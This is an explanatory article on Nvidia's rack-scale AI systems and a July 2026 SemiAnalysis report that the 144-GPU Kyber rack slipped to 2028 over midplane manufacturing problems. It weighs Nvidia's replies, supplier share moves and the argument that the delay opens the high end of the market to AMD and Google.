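# Does the reported delay of Nvidia's Kyber rack open the high-end AI market to AMD and Google?

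## What is an AI rack, and why does Nvidia now sell whole racks?

An AI rack, or rack-scale system, is a cabinet of processors, switches, power supplies and cooling equipment that a manufacturer designs and sells as one computer. Laboratories and cloud companies fill data centres with these racks to train large AI models and to run those models for users (inference). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, introduced a rack with 72 of its chips in 2024 and plans a successor with 144, Kyber NVL144. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia answered that its roadmap was intact, and commentators began to argue that the delay could send business to AMD, which has the Helios rack, and to Google, which has Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Judging that argument requires knowing why anyone wants 72 or 144 chips in one cabinet.

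### Why one chip is not enough

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw video games, but it also suits neural networks, because running them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers.

Two words for the hardware are easy to mix up. A die is one piece of silicon, and a package is the finished chip, which may hold several dies. Factories can print only so large a die, so Nvidia puts two big ones side by side in each package of its Blackwell and Rubin generations. The 72 in NVL72 counts packages. (In 2025 Nvidia counted dies for a while and called its coming 72-package Rubin rack "NVL144", so older articles use that number for a different machine from Kyber.)

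Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and hold the model while the GPU works on it. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* lists up to 288 gigabytes of HBM per GPU for the Blackwell Ultra rack, the second version of the NVL72. That is up to about 21 terabytes across all 72 GPUs.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs 1,000 gigabytes to store them at one byte each. That is more than three of those GPUs can hold, even before counting the working memory the model needs while it handles a long document. A common training method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the corrections it is making to the parameters and running averages of those corrections. That comes to 16 terabytes, or the memory of about 56 GPUs.

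So engineers split the model across several GPUs. One way is to cut each big table of numbers into strips and give each GPU one strip. Each GPU multiplies its own strip, and then they all swap partial results before the next layer of the model can start. A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the swap repeats at every layer for every token. The GPUs may sit idle while the data travels.

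This is why an AI data centre has two kinds of network. The scale-up domain is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work almost as one processor. Nvidia's link for this is NVLink. The scale-out network is slower and connects many such groups into a cluster. In a datasheet for the first NVL72 rack, the server maker Supermicro (2025) lists NVLink at 1.8 terabytes per second. The scale-out cards in the Blackwell Ultra rack reach 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes. The NVLink figure adds both directions together, so NVLink is about nine times as fast in each direction. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the scale-up domain, and a bigger domain lets them keep more of it there.

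### Inside an NVL72 rack

Every NVL72 system so far uses the Oberon rack design. From the front, the rack looks like a stack of flat metal trays. The *Hardware* page of Nvidia's manual for the GB200 version lists 18 compute trays, nine switch trays, two switches for management traffic, power shelves, a copper cable backplane, a bus bar and pipes for liquid cooling.

Each compute tray holds four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare work for the GPUs. The rack's 18 trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* reports Nvidia's speed figures of 80 petaflops per tray and about 1.4 exaflops (1.4 billion billion operations a second) for the rack, using very low-precision four-bit numbers.

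The switch trays carry data between GPUs and do no model calculations. They hold 18 switch chips, two per tray, and every GPU has one NVLink connection to each chip, so data moving between any two GPUs passes through only one switch. Nvidia puts these trays in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays above them and eight below, which keeps the connections short. They need to be short because they are copper, and at 200 gigabits per second per lane an electrical signal fades within a couple of metres. About 5,000 cables run up the back of the rack in ready-made cartridges.

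When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented the rack in March 2024, he said that optical links would have burned another 20 kilowatts. Passive copper burns almost nothing. The price of copper is reach: it confines the scale-up domain to roughly one cabinet, or two neighbouring ones. (Nvidia did offer the 72 GPUs spread over two racks as well.)

Power comes in from the building as high-voltage alternating current. Power shelves convert it to direct current and feed it into the bus bar, a thick metal conductor down the back of the rack. The bar is rated at 1,400 amps, according to slides from the 2025 Hot Chips conference. The slides also describe "blind mate" connectors for the cables and coolant, which join automatically at the back when a technician slides a tray in from the front.

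The whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts. According to SemiAnalysis, a rack of ordinary servers draws up to 12 kilowatts, and a rack of air-cooled H100s, the previous generation of GPU, draws about 40. Fans cannot remove 120 kilowatts of heat from one cabinet, so coolant has to run through the trays. Air still does some of the cooling. In its version of the Blackwell Ultra rack, Lenovo assigns 118 kilowatts to liquid and 18 to air. A buyer whose building has no liquid cooling cannot simply install one of these racks.

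### From graphics cards to racks

For its first two decades Nvidia mostly sold single GPUs, either as chips or on cards that customers installed in ordinary computers. AI researchers bought the same cards as gamers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. They split the network between the cards because it did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, the same problem that racks solve today.

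In April 2016 Nvidia introduced the DGX-1, a $129,000 server with eight GPUs connected by the first version of NVLink. Eight GPUs per server remained usual through the Hopper generation of 2022. During this period, large customers typically bought individual servers. Nvidia supplied a board with eight GPUs already linked, a server maker added CPUs, network cards and fans, and the customer decided how to arrange the servers in racks and wire them together. Nvidia still offers an eight-GPU board, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which works with Nvidia's own CPUs or with x86 CPUs, the kind Intel and AMD make.

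The GB200 NVL72 of 2024 made the scale-up domain nine times larger, and Nvidia began selling a full rack as one product. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Huang called it "the world's first rack-scale architecture" and said that the company had to reinvent its supply chain and rework its software to build it. "First" overstates the case, because Google had been wiring its TPUs into large machines since 2017, but the system does seem to have been difficult to build.

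Nvidia expanded the product again at the CES trade show in January 2026, when it launched the Rubin platform, a set of six chips it had designed together. *Signal Integrity Journal* lists them as the Vera CPU, the Rubin GPU, the NVLink 6 switch, two kinds of chip for moving data in and out of servers, and an Ethernet switch. In March Nvidia added a seventh, the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for very fast inference. The main product is still a 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, but customers can also buy a "pod" of 40 racks, with five types of rack built from the seven chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A pod has 1,152 GPUs, as many as sixteen NVL72 racks, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026).

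Production shipments of Vera Rubin began in August 2026. The platform brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), nearly a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data centre revenue. Racks were already running at CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Nebius and Google Cloud, according to Nvidia's release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Google therefore rents out Nvidia's racks as well as its own TPUs.

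Nvidia designs the rack and supplies its most important parts, but other companies assemble it. Server makers such as Supermicro and Lenovo sell their own versions, and Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the assembly. Nvidia has also contributed the rack and tray specifications to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares data centre designs. Any qualified firm can therefore build the metalwork, though few can replace the components inside it.

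### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia sells whole racks first of all because they bring in more money. It measures this per gigawatt of data centre, since its customers are short of electricity. On the August call Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, put the company's revenue opportunity at $18 billion per gigawatt in the Hopper generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang added that a gigawatt of data centre cost about $30 billion in total some five years ago and costs $60 billion now. If those round numbers are right, Nvidia's share of the total has risen from 60% to about 67%, and most of its gain comes from the doubling of the total. The $40 billion is also roughly an upper limit, since it is for a customer who buys the CPUs, the networks and the Groq accelerators along with the GPUs.

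Revenue per GPU is harder to estimate because Nvidia published neither a shipment count nor an average price for the Vera Rubin racks (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Kress also said on the August call that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is roughly $113,000 per GPU, including its share of everything else Nvidia would sell to the site.

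Networking shows the change most clearly because Nvidia reported it separately for years. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, networking brought in $14.8 billion of Nvidia's $75.2 billion in data centre revenue, or just under 20% (Nvidia, 2026). The growth rates in the same release imply a share of about 13% a year earlier. In the autumn of 2025, the share was 16%, based on the figures in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

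Racks explain only part of that rise. Eberly's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* attributes it to both demand for NVLink and strong sales of Nvidia's scale-out products. Nvidia does not publish the split, nor does it report revenue separately for "racks" or "systems". In May 2026 it began to sort data centre revenue by type of customer, which makes the contribution of racks harder to estimate from outside. On the August call Kress said only that networking had grown 18% over the previous quarter. Data centre revenue grew at the same pace, so networking's share probably stayed near 20%.

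Selling whole racks also gives Nvidia more control over the parts inside. In an eight-GPU server, the CPU usually came from Intel or AMD, and the customer could choose its own network gear. In an NVL72 rack, the CPU is normally Nvidia's, and so are the NVLink switches. Grace CPUs alone brought in more than $5 billion over the twelve months to July 2026. Huang told analysts that customers "can still mix and match" but that most lack the skills or the desire to. Nvidia has begun to open the rack to other companies' processors through NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets customers connect their own custom chips to Nvidia's links. Nvidia may then lose the GPU sale but still sell the equipment around the chip.

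Blackwood adds that when vendors sell complete systems, buyers compare network bandwidth, memory, cooling and the share of time the whole installation is busy, as well as chip speed. A rival with an excellent chip but no rack now has a much harder time persuading buyers than it did in 2020.

### What Nvidia risks

A company that sells chips can ship whatever it has ready, but a company that sells racks has to wait for every part. It can't sell a rack with 72 working GPUs and no switch trays. Suppose a rack depends on seven new chips, each with an independent 95% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all seven are ready on time is only about 70%, even before counting cables, pumps and memory. The parts that have arrived tie up cash while the company waits for the rest. Nvidia's inventory rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, which Kress attributed to preparations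 for the Vera Rubin launch.

Nvidia acknowledges the exposure in the standard warnings at the end of its results. It says that it relies on other firms to "manufacture, assemble, package and test" its products, and that those products could unexpectedly lose performance when built into systems. Lawyers write such lists to be exhaustive, so they are weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

The launch record is better evidence of where the difficulty lies. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that large cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the Grace Blackwell racks had needed. There could be several reasons, but an obvious one is that Nvidia put its new chips into the third generation of a rack design that its suppliers and customers already knew. Kyber is a new rack design, so it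 lacks that advantage.

### The high end of the market

The high end of the AI hardware market consists of the largest systems. Their buyers are frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, and hyperscalers, which run very large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are hyperscalers. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another two million GPUs by the middle of 2028. If all of them came in NVL72 racks, Amazon would need nearly 28,000 racks.

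No figure in Nvidia's accounts matches this market exactly. The closest is "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies and made up $49 billion of the $89 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. It includes some sales outside this market, because cloud companies also buy eight-GPU servers for ordinary business customers. It also omits sales to smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, from which the laboratories rent much of their computing. Nvidia reports those sales under a different heading, together with sales to factories, banks and governments. Kress expected the laboratories that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the coming year.

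High-end buyers differ from Nvidia's other customers in more than size. Kress described most of the others as having "no interest in designing their own custom silicon", but many high-end buyers are interested. Google has its TPUs, and when the analyst Vivek Arya pressed Huang on the August call about Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, he pointed out that both were designing their own chips.

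## What did SemiAnalysis report about Kyber, and what has Nvidia said?

Kyber is Nvidia's plan to double the scale-up domain while keeping it inside one cabinet. Nvidia showed a prototype at its GTC conference in March 2025 and a much-changed version at the 2026 conference. SemiAnalysis reported a delay less than four months later, and Nvidia's four-word reply did not mention Kyber.

### The rack at GTC 2026

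A week after the 2026 conference, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, described the parts of the new version for SemiAnalysis. It has two card cages, or canisters, each holding 18 compute blades. Each blade carries four Rubin Ultra GPUs and two Vera CPUs, for a total of 144 GPUs and 72 CPUs in the rack. The blades stand upright, so Nvidia can pack them more tightly than Oberon's flat trays.

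Behind them are 12 switch blades with six NVLink switch chips each, or 72 chips in all. Each GPU has 72 lanes (a lane is one pair of wires) and each switch chip has 144, so every GPU can have one lane to every chip. Data can therefore pass between any two GPUs through a single switch chip, as in an NVL72 rack. Each GPU can send 14.4 terabits, or 1.8 terabytes, per second, twice the Blackwell rate. This layout can connect at most 144 GPUs, because each switch chip has only 144 lanes. A bigger domain needs better switch chips, a second layer of switches, or a network in which GPUs share some of the lanes.

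Kyber replaces Oberon's copper cables with a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack. Compute blades plug into one side and switch blades into the other. Nvidia calls the midplane the "orthogonal backplane". Each rack has two, one per canister, and every switch blade plugs into both. Kyber still needs short copper cables inside each switch blade, because the switch chips are too far from the midplane for ordinary circuit-board wiring.

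The 2025 prototype had the same number of GPUs, but in four canisters and with only two on each blade. Nvidia has therefore doubled the number of GPUs per midplane from 36 to 72. The new design needs fewer midplanes, but each has to carry twice as many connections, which may have made the part harder to produce.

Nvidia had not finished the design in March. Patel and colleagues warned that they were describing prototypes built for the earlier Rubin chip and that Nvidia would redo the rack for Rubin Ultra. The switch blade on display had twelve connectors to the midplane, but they expected the production version to have six denser ones. Nvidia was also considering attaching the copper cables directly to the switch chip's package to reduce signal loss.

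The rack's power supply is also new. Nvidia described the 2025 prototype as a 600-kilowatt rack, five times the draw of an NVL72, and did not restate the figure for the 2026 version. Supplying 600 kilowatts would take 12,000 amps at the roughly 50 volts that Oberon uses but only 750 amps at 800 volts, so Nvidia plans to feed Kyber with 800-volt direct current from a separate power cabinet. In June 2026, before it wrote about the midplane, SemiAnalysis said that large shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt equipment had slipped to 2028, according to the news site Coinlive, which was relaying another outlet's summary.

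### Two meanings of NVL144 and NVL576

In older coverage of Kyber, both numbers refer to different systems than they do now, because Nvidia reassigned them when it stopped counting dies in 2026.

| Name | Meaning in 2025 (dies) | Meaning in 2026 (packages) |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Oberon rack: 72 Rubin packages with two dies each. Nvidia now sells it as Vera Rubin NVL72. | One Kyber rack: 144 Rubin Ultra packages. |
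| NVL576 | One Kyber rack: 144 Rubin Ultra packages with four dies each. | Eight Oberon racks joined by optical links: 576 Rubin Ultra packages. |

An article from 2025 about "NVL576" is therefore about Kyber, while the NVL576 in SemiAnalysis's July posts is eight racks of the older design, Oberon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) mistakenly describes the faulty midplane as a board that connects eight Oberon racks. The midplane sits inside a single Kyber rack, and optical links would connect the eight Oberon racks.

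### The claims of July 2026

SemiAnalysis published its report in six posts on X on July 5 (the morning of July 6 in China). *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 龙's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, goes through them one by one. In March, Patel and colleagues had expected Rubin Ultra to come in four sizes: the 72-GPU Oberon rack, the 144-GPU Kyber rack, a 288-GPU pair of Kyber racks that Nvidia had not announced, and the 576-GPU system.

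SemiAnalysis's main claim was that Kyber NVL144 had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was too hard to manufacture. Nvidia had promised the rack for the second half of 2027, so a delay of that length probably means the second half of 2028. Systems that join two Kyber racks would also be delayed, because they depend on the single rack.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had tried and abandoned a stopgap called NVL72x2. It would have joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper NVLink cables, reaching 144 GPUs without a midplane. Cloud companies and hyperscalers objected to what SemiAnalysis called its "odd design and heavy operational burden" (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). The objection is easy to believe, because a second rack against the back of an Oberon rack would cover the connections that technicians need to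 reach. A double-depth machine also does not fit the usual data centre layout of rows separated by aisles.

SemiAnalysis was less certain about NVL576, which it said would likely be delayed or ship only in small volumes. The eight racks are too far apart for copper links, so their switches need optical ones. An earlier prototype with Blackwell chips used pluggable optics, separate modules that convert electrical signals to light at the edge of the equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, these modules added so much cost that the system made no economic sense. The alternative is co-packaged optics (CPO), which puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. In its June note, SemiAnalysis did not expect volume production of CPO until 2028 or 2029 because of too many faulty connections to the optical parts, the difficulty of integrating them with the chip, and cost.

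The claim about NVL576 was the least new. Patel and colleagues had already written in March that the system would appear in low volumes for testing, and that CPO between GPUs would not reach real volumes until Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. A buyer who had read this would not have been counting on a 576-GPU system in 2027.

SemiAnalysis's last claim was that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and kept a version with two, which SemiAnalysis said would deliver about half the performance in practice. The cancellation had already been reported around June 30. The likely reason, according to an earlier Wccftech report, is poor yield and warping. The dies in a package sit on a shared base, and the package bends because its materials expand by different amounts when they heat up. Larger packages bend more, and bending can break the tiny connections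 underneath.

Wccftech, by contrast, expected Nvidia to keep the promised performance by mounting four of the smaller packages in each server in a "2+2" layout, and pointed out that the blades at GTC already held four. That layout does not seem to provide enough dies. Nvidia originally planned to put 144 packages of four dies each in a Kyber rack, for a total of 576 dies. Thirty-six blades with four packages each still make 144 packages, but at two dies per package the rack would have 288 dies, half the planned number. SemiAnalysis's "about half" is the better estimate unless Nvidia changes the rack again or gets much more performance from each die.

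The reported cut to Rubin Ultra matters even if the midplane works. 龙 observes that a Kyber rack delivered on schedule would still have far less computing power than Nvidia first announced. The cut also leaves Rubin Ultra with two compute dies, the same number as the Rubin chip it is supposed to improve on.

Together, the claims leave only Rubin Ultra in the 72-GPU Oberon rack on the March list for 2027. SemiAnalysis concluded that Nvidia had "no proven solution to expand the scale-up world size for Rubin Ultra", where "world size" means the number of chips in the scale-up domain, and that this left an opening for AMD and Google. It still expected Nvidia to make up the gap with many more Oberon racks, and its forecast for Nvidia's data centre computing revenue in the second half of the fiscal year was 20% above Wall Street's. The reported delay did not include the Rubin racks of 2026.

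### Why the midplane is hard to make

SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on the midplane, which it said "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". Most of the engineering figures that circulated later came from other people. Tom's Hardware credits them to "trade analyses" and 龙 to "technical analysis", and neither names the analysts. The figures below on layers, line widths and materials are therefore less certain than Patel and colleagues' description of the rack.

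The difficulty starts with the number of connections. One midplane serves 72 GPUs with 72 lanes each, or 5,184 pairs of wires. Each GPU has six lanes to each of the 12 switch blades, one for every chip on the blade, so its wires have to spread across the whole board. Because all 72 GPUs connect this way, their wires must cross.

The board's name refers to the right angle at which compute trays meet switch trays. This layout removes the need for thousands of cables, according to a TheStreet article carried by the Miami Herald (2026). In the simplest machine of this kind, every upright card crosses every horizontal one, and a connector at each crossing joins the two directly, so the board needs hardly any wiring of its own. Kyber's midplane cannot be that simple because, by Patel and colleagues' count, it has 72 connectors on the GPU side and 36 larger ones on the switch side. The connectors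 therefore do not match one to one, and the board has to carry signals sideways between them.

Two wires cannot cross on the same layer of a circuit board without touching, so designers add layers. The trade analyses describe a midplane with 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes by pressing together three 26-layer boards. A server motherboard typically has fewer than 20 layers. The midplane is reportedly close to a square metre. Its copper lines, and the gaps between them, are 25 micrometres wide or less, about a third the width of a human hair.

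Pressing three boards into one creates new problems. The layers must line up over the whole area, but heat and pressure make each board shrink or stretch a little. Metal-lined holes carry signals between layers, and in a thick board these holes are deep and narrow, which makes them hard to drill straight and plate evenly. If a hole continues past the layer where its signal leaves, the leftover stub reflects part of the signal. Manufacturers can drill out the stub from the back, but this adds another risk of damaging the board.

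The materials also make the midplane harder to manufacture. Ordinary circuit boards are made of glass cloth and resin, which absorb too much of a very fast signal. According to 龙, the midplane combines a top-grade laminate known as M9 with quartz cloth and PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans. These materials absorb less, but quartz wears out drill bits, and few things stick well to PTFE, which has to bond to the layers around it.

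Tom's Hardware and 龙 put Kyber's signal speed in the 448-gigabit class, while Patel and colleagues describe lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Both can be right, because Kyber sends data in both directions at once over the same pair of wires, at a raw rate of about 224 gigabits per second each way, or 448 in total. This saves wires but leaves less room for error. Each end has to subtract the signal it is sending to read the one coming in, and any unevenness in the line sends back an echo that the receiver can misread as data. This helps explain the reported requirement that impedance, a measure of how the line responds to a fast signal, stay within 5% of its target.

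Finally, if one of Oberon's cables is bad, the manufacturer can find it in testing and replace the cartridge, but a single bad pair among the 5,184 on a midplane may ruin the entire board. To use invented odds, if each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that can't be repaired, only about 60% of boards would have no such flaws. At 1 in 100,000, the share would rise to 95%. This illustrates how Nvidia could have working midplanes to show on stage and still be unable to buy them by the thousand.

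Nvidia could in principle go back to cables, but the usual objection is that it would need more than 20,000 of them and a rack over 30% heavier. The origin of this estimate is unclear. The Miami Herald attributes it to SemiAnalysis, Tom's Hardware does not, and 龙 again credits "technical analysis". The cable count also looks high. Oberon uses about 5,000 cables for 72 GPUs, and 144 GPUs with 72 pairs each come to 10,368. Doubling that gives 20,736, which would be right if each pair carried data in only one direction. The March article by Patel and colleagues gives the same number for the extra wiring needed to join two Kyber racks, so someone may have applied it to the wrong machine. Even 10,000 cables would be twice what Oberon has, in a cabinet with much less free space, so Nvidia's reason for wanting a board still holds.

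### Nvidia's reply

On the afternoon of July 6, an Nvidia representative told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact." The publication asked follow-up questions but got no further details. It noted that Nvidia could have meant its original roadmap or an already revised version.

In *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, Li (2026) described the reply as a denial of reports of a possible delay to 2028 and wrote that Nvidia had said its product roadmap was unchanged. "Unchanged" would be a stronger claim than "intact", but it is a paraphrase. The sentence Nvidia gave Tom's Hardware includes no year for Kyber and no mention of the midplane, the abandoned stopgap or the four-die chip.

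Nvidia's reply is least convincing about the chip. If Nvidia dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra, its plans changed, and "intact" can only mean that a product called Rubin Ultra will still arrive in 2027. Nvidia could easily have corrected the report if it was wrong about the chip. The vague reply therefore slightly favours SemiAnalysis, but it is weak evidence because companies often refuse to discuss unreleased products, even when a rumour about them is false.

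Jensen Huang spoke publicly about a week later. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reported on July 15 that Huang had said production of Vera Rubin machines was on track, which was not in dispute, and had not addressed the rumoured delay of Kyber from 2027 to 2028.

### Suppliers and their shares

DIGITIMES also asked companies in Taiwan that build Nvidia's hardware, and supply-chain sources there thought the matter was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market dominance or the server supply chain (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). They could be right even if Kyber is delayed. The sources know the business, but they also have an interest in playing down the problem. A Taiwanese assembler that builds Oberon racks in 2027 instead of Kyber racks still has plenty of work.

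Shares in companies that make circuit boards and their materials fell after the report. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* lists drops of 18% for Kingboard Laminates in Hong Kong, 11% for Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, 10% for Elite Material in Taiwan, and as much as 10% for Ibiden, a Japanese manufacturer whose largest customer is Nvidia. Nvidia's own shares barely moved, according to The Next Web.

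This pattern fits the content of the report. Kingboard and Elite make the laminates that go into circuit boards, and a 78-layer midplane would use a lot of expensive laminate that an Oberon rack does not need. Nvidia, however, could sell a customer an Oberon rack instead of a Kyber one. But the size of the falls is weak evidence of whether the report was true. Kingboard had gained more than 470% since the start of the year. Samsung Electro-Mechanics had gained more than 600%, so even after an 11% fall its shares were worth over six times their January price. Gary Tan of the fund manager Allspring Global Investments attributed the falls mostly to investors taking profits, and said that a Kyber delay would not necessarily reduce spending on AI. Shawn Oh of the Korean broker NH Investment & Securities saw them as a sign of growing uncertainty about Nvidia's expansion plans.

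### How the claim stands in December 2026

Only one research firm has reported the delay, and it remains unconfirmed. Kyber was still in the news after July. A Russian news item from August 16, *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (MPAK, 2026), put the rack at 340 terabytes of memory and $41.6 million, or about $289,000 per GPU. The memory works out to 2.4 terabytes per GPU, eight times the HBM on a Blackwell Ultra, so the total presumably includes memory attached to the CPUs. People were evidently still estimating the rack's price, but the price doesn't indicate when it will ship.

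In Nvidia's November 17 results release, Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive that week, said that "our roadmap is on track". After the earnings call, Kerravala summarised the plan as Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, with supply agreements that run to the end of the decade. These dates are for generations of chips and don't show when 144 of those chips will come in one rack.

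Nvidia's statements also fit SemiAnalysis's account quite well. Nvidia always planned to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks as well as in Kyber, so it can launch the chip on time in 2027 without a working Kyber midplane. Patel and colleagues' March list also puts Feynman in both racks. If Kyber arrives in the second half of 2028, it will come out the same year as Feynman, and Nvidia might skip the Rubin Ultra version of Kyber or build only a few. Every public statement about the roadmap could then prove true even though no customer could buy a 144-GPU rack in 2027.

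A Kyber delay is more likely than not. SemiAnalysis named a specific part that is clearly hard to make, in a rack that Nvidia was still redesigning in March. Tom's Hardware gave Nvidia a chance in July to end the argument by saying that Kyber would ship in 2027, and Nvidia did not say so. SemiAnalysis can be wrong, and AMD has disputed its earlier report of a delay to AMD's own rack. The length of any Kyber delay is harder to judge because it depends on how quickly a few board makers learn to press 78 layers together.

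## What is the argument that the delay helps AMD and Google?

In the same posts that reported the delay, SemiAnalysis drew a conclusion about Nvidia's rivals, which concerned how many chips each company could join in one scale-up domain. Within a day, news sites were repeating it in broader terms. The Next Web wrote that the delay "hands AMD and Google a rare opening", and The Decoder wrote that it gives them "a timing advantage". About a week later, the investment columnist Geoffrey Seiler made the claim part of a case for both companies' shares.

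### SemiAnalysis's version

The original claim is narrow. According to 龙's Chinese version of the posts, Nvidia's 72-package limit for Rubin Ultra leaves room for competitors such as AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU 8i to pass Rubin Ultra in scale-up ability. The MI500X comes after the MI455X, the GPU in AMD's Helios rack. The TPU 8i is the inference chip in Google's eighth generation. (SemiAnalysis called it "TPUv8i Broadfly". The Miami Herald's *Nvidia's reported AI delay gives rivals an opening* printed "broadly", which turned a technical name into an adverb.)

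Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) later predicted in SemiAnalysis's *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's MI500 generation would join 256 GPUs across three racks. That is about three and a half times the 72 in Oberon and more than the 144 in a Kyber rack, so by GPU count AMD would beat a single Kyber even if Nvidia shipped it on time. Only the pair of linked Kyber racks, with 288 GPUs, would have given Nvidia the lead.

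AMD may struggle to build its larger domain too. Shan and colleagues think links between the three racks will probably need either co-packaged optics or copper cables attached directly to the chip package. Wccftech also expects the MI500 to rely heavily on co-packaged optics. SemiAnalysis doubted that co-packaged optics would be ready in volume for Nvidia in 2027, and the same doubt applies to AMD unless it can use copper instead.

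On July 25, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that AMD could gain share while Nvidia's revenue kept growing massively, because the whole market is expanding. SemiAnalysis had once given AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI chips, but now gave it "a great chance of success" if it could solve two problems: the slow start of Helios production and a shortage of stable GPU clusters on which AMD's own programmers could test their software.

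They attributed the upgrade to a year of using AMD's software, which had improved. Kyber had little to do with it. The idea that Nvidia was losing ground also predated July. On June 30, the site that published 龙's article ran a headline quoting SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's share was being eroded.

### Seiler's column

Seiler's Motley Fool column, *Did Nvidia's 2028 Rack Delay Under Jensen Huang Open a Door*, makes a fuller argument than the news stories do. It begins with Nvidia's move from single GPUs to whole racks. Seiler says Nvidia has largely kept competitors out of the high end through "an aggressive technology roadmap", presumably because a rival that caught up with one generation soon faced the next. Now "physical manufacturing limits could finally be catching up to it". If Nvidia has to slow down, AMD and Google could gain a foothold.

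The argument depends largely on whether Nvidia's speed in releasing new hardware is what kept rivals out. The Miami Herald article instead attributes Nvidia's position to CUDA (the software programmers use to control Nvidia's GPUs), the developers who know it, Nvidia's relationships with cloud companies, and the hardware customers already own. A late rack would not weaken any of these. If they matter more than the pace of new hardware, AMD and Google could have an extra year and still win few customers.

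Seiler calls software AMD's biggest challenge. But AMD has greatly improved ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, and programmers increasingly use tools that sit above both, such as Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI for writing GPU code without using CUDA directly. Seiler thinks this has narrowed the gap, especially for inference. AMD also builds its packages from many small dies and can fit more memory into each package, and it recently bought Mext, which makes software for using memory more efficiently. Seiler concludes that AMD is well placed to offer a high-end inference server.

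These points may all be true, but they don't depend on Kyber being late. They support the view that AMD can compete, which is a different claim from the one in the headline. The point about memory comes closest to connecting the two claims, although Seiler doesn't connect them. A package with more memory holds a larger piece of a model, so the whole model fits in fewer packages. AMD might therefore do with 72 GPUs some of what Nvidia hoped to do with more. But the column doesn't mention Helios or the MI500X, and it gives no date for any AMD system.

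Seiler's argument about Google depends more on the delay than the argument about AMD does. Seiler describes TPUs as highly regarded and cost-efficient, and says that the next generation will have chips for both training and inference. A late Kyber could make them more attractive to customers who want a complete system "without the risk of delay or the cost of Nvidia's premium platform". This is reasonable for buyers who were planning to wait for a rack with 144 GPUs, but buyers who only want to avoid delays can also order an Oberon rack, which Nvidia is already shipping. Seiler offers no evidence that Google's next systems will arrive on time.

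The last step of the argument is the most persuasive. Seiler writes that neither company has to replace Nvidia, because even a piece of the high end would be a big boost. The arithmetic supports this for AMD. If AMD took 5% of Nvidia's $49 billion in quarterly hyperscale revenue, at Nvidia's prices, it would gain about $2.5 billion. That is almost a fifth of the $13.1 billion in total revenue that analysts expected AMD to make in the third quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). Nvidia would lose less than 3% of its data centre revenue. The same amount would matter much less to Google's parent, Alphabet, which takes in more than $100 billion a quarter.

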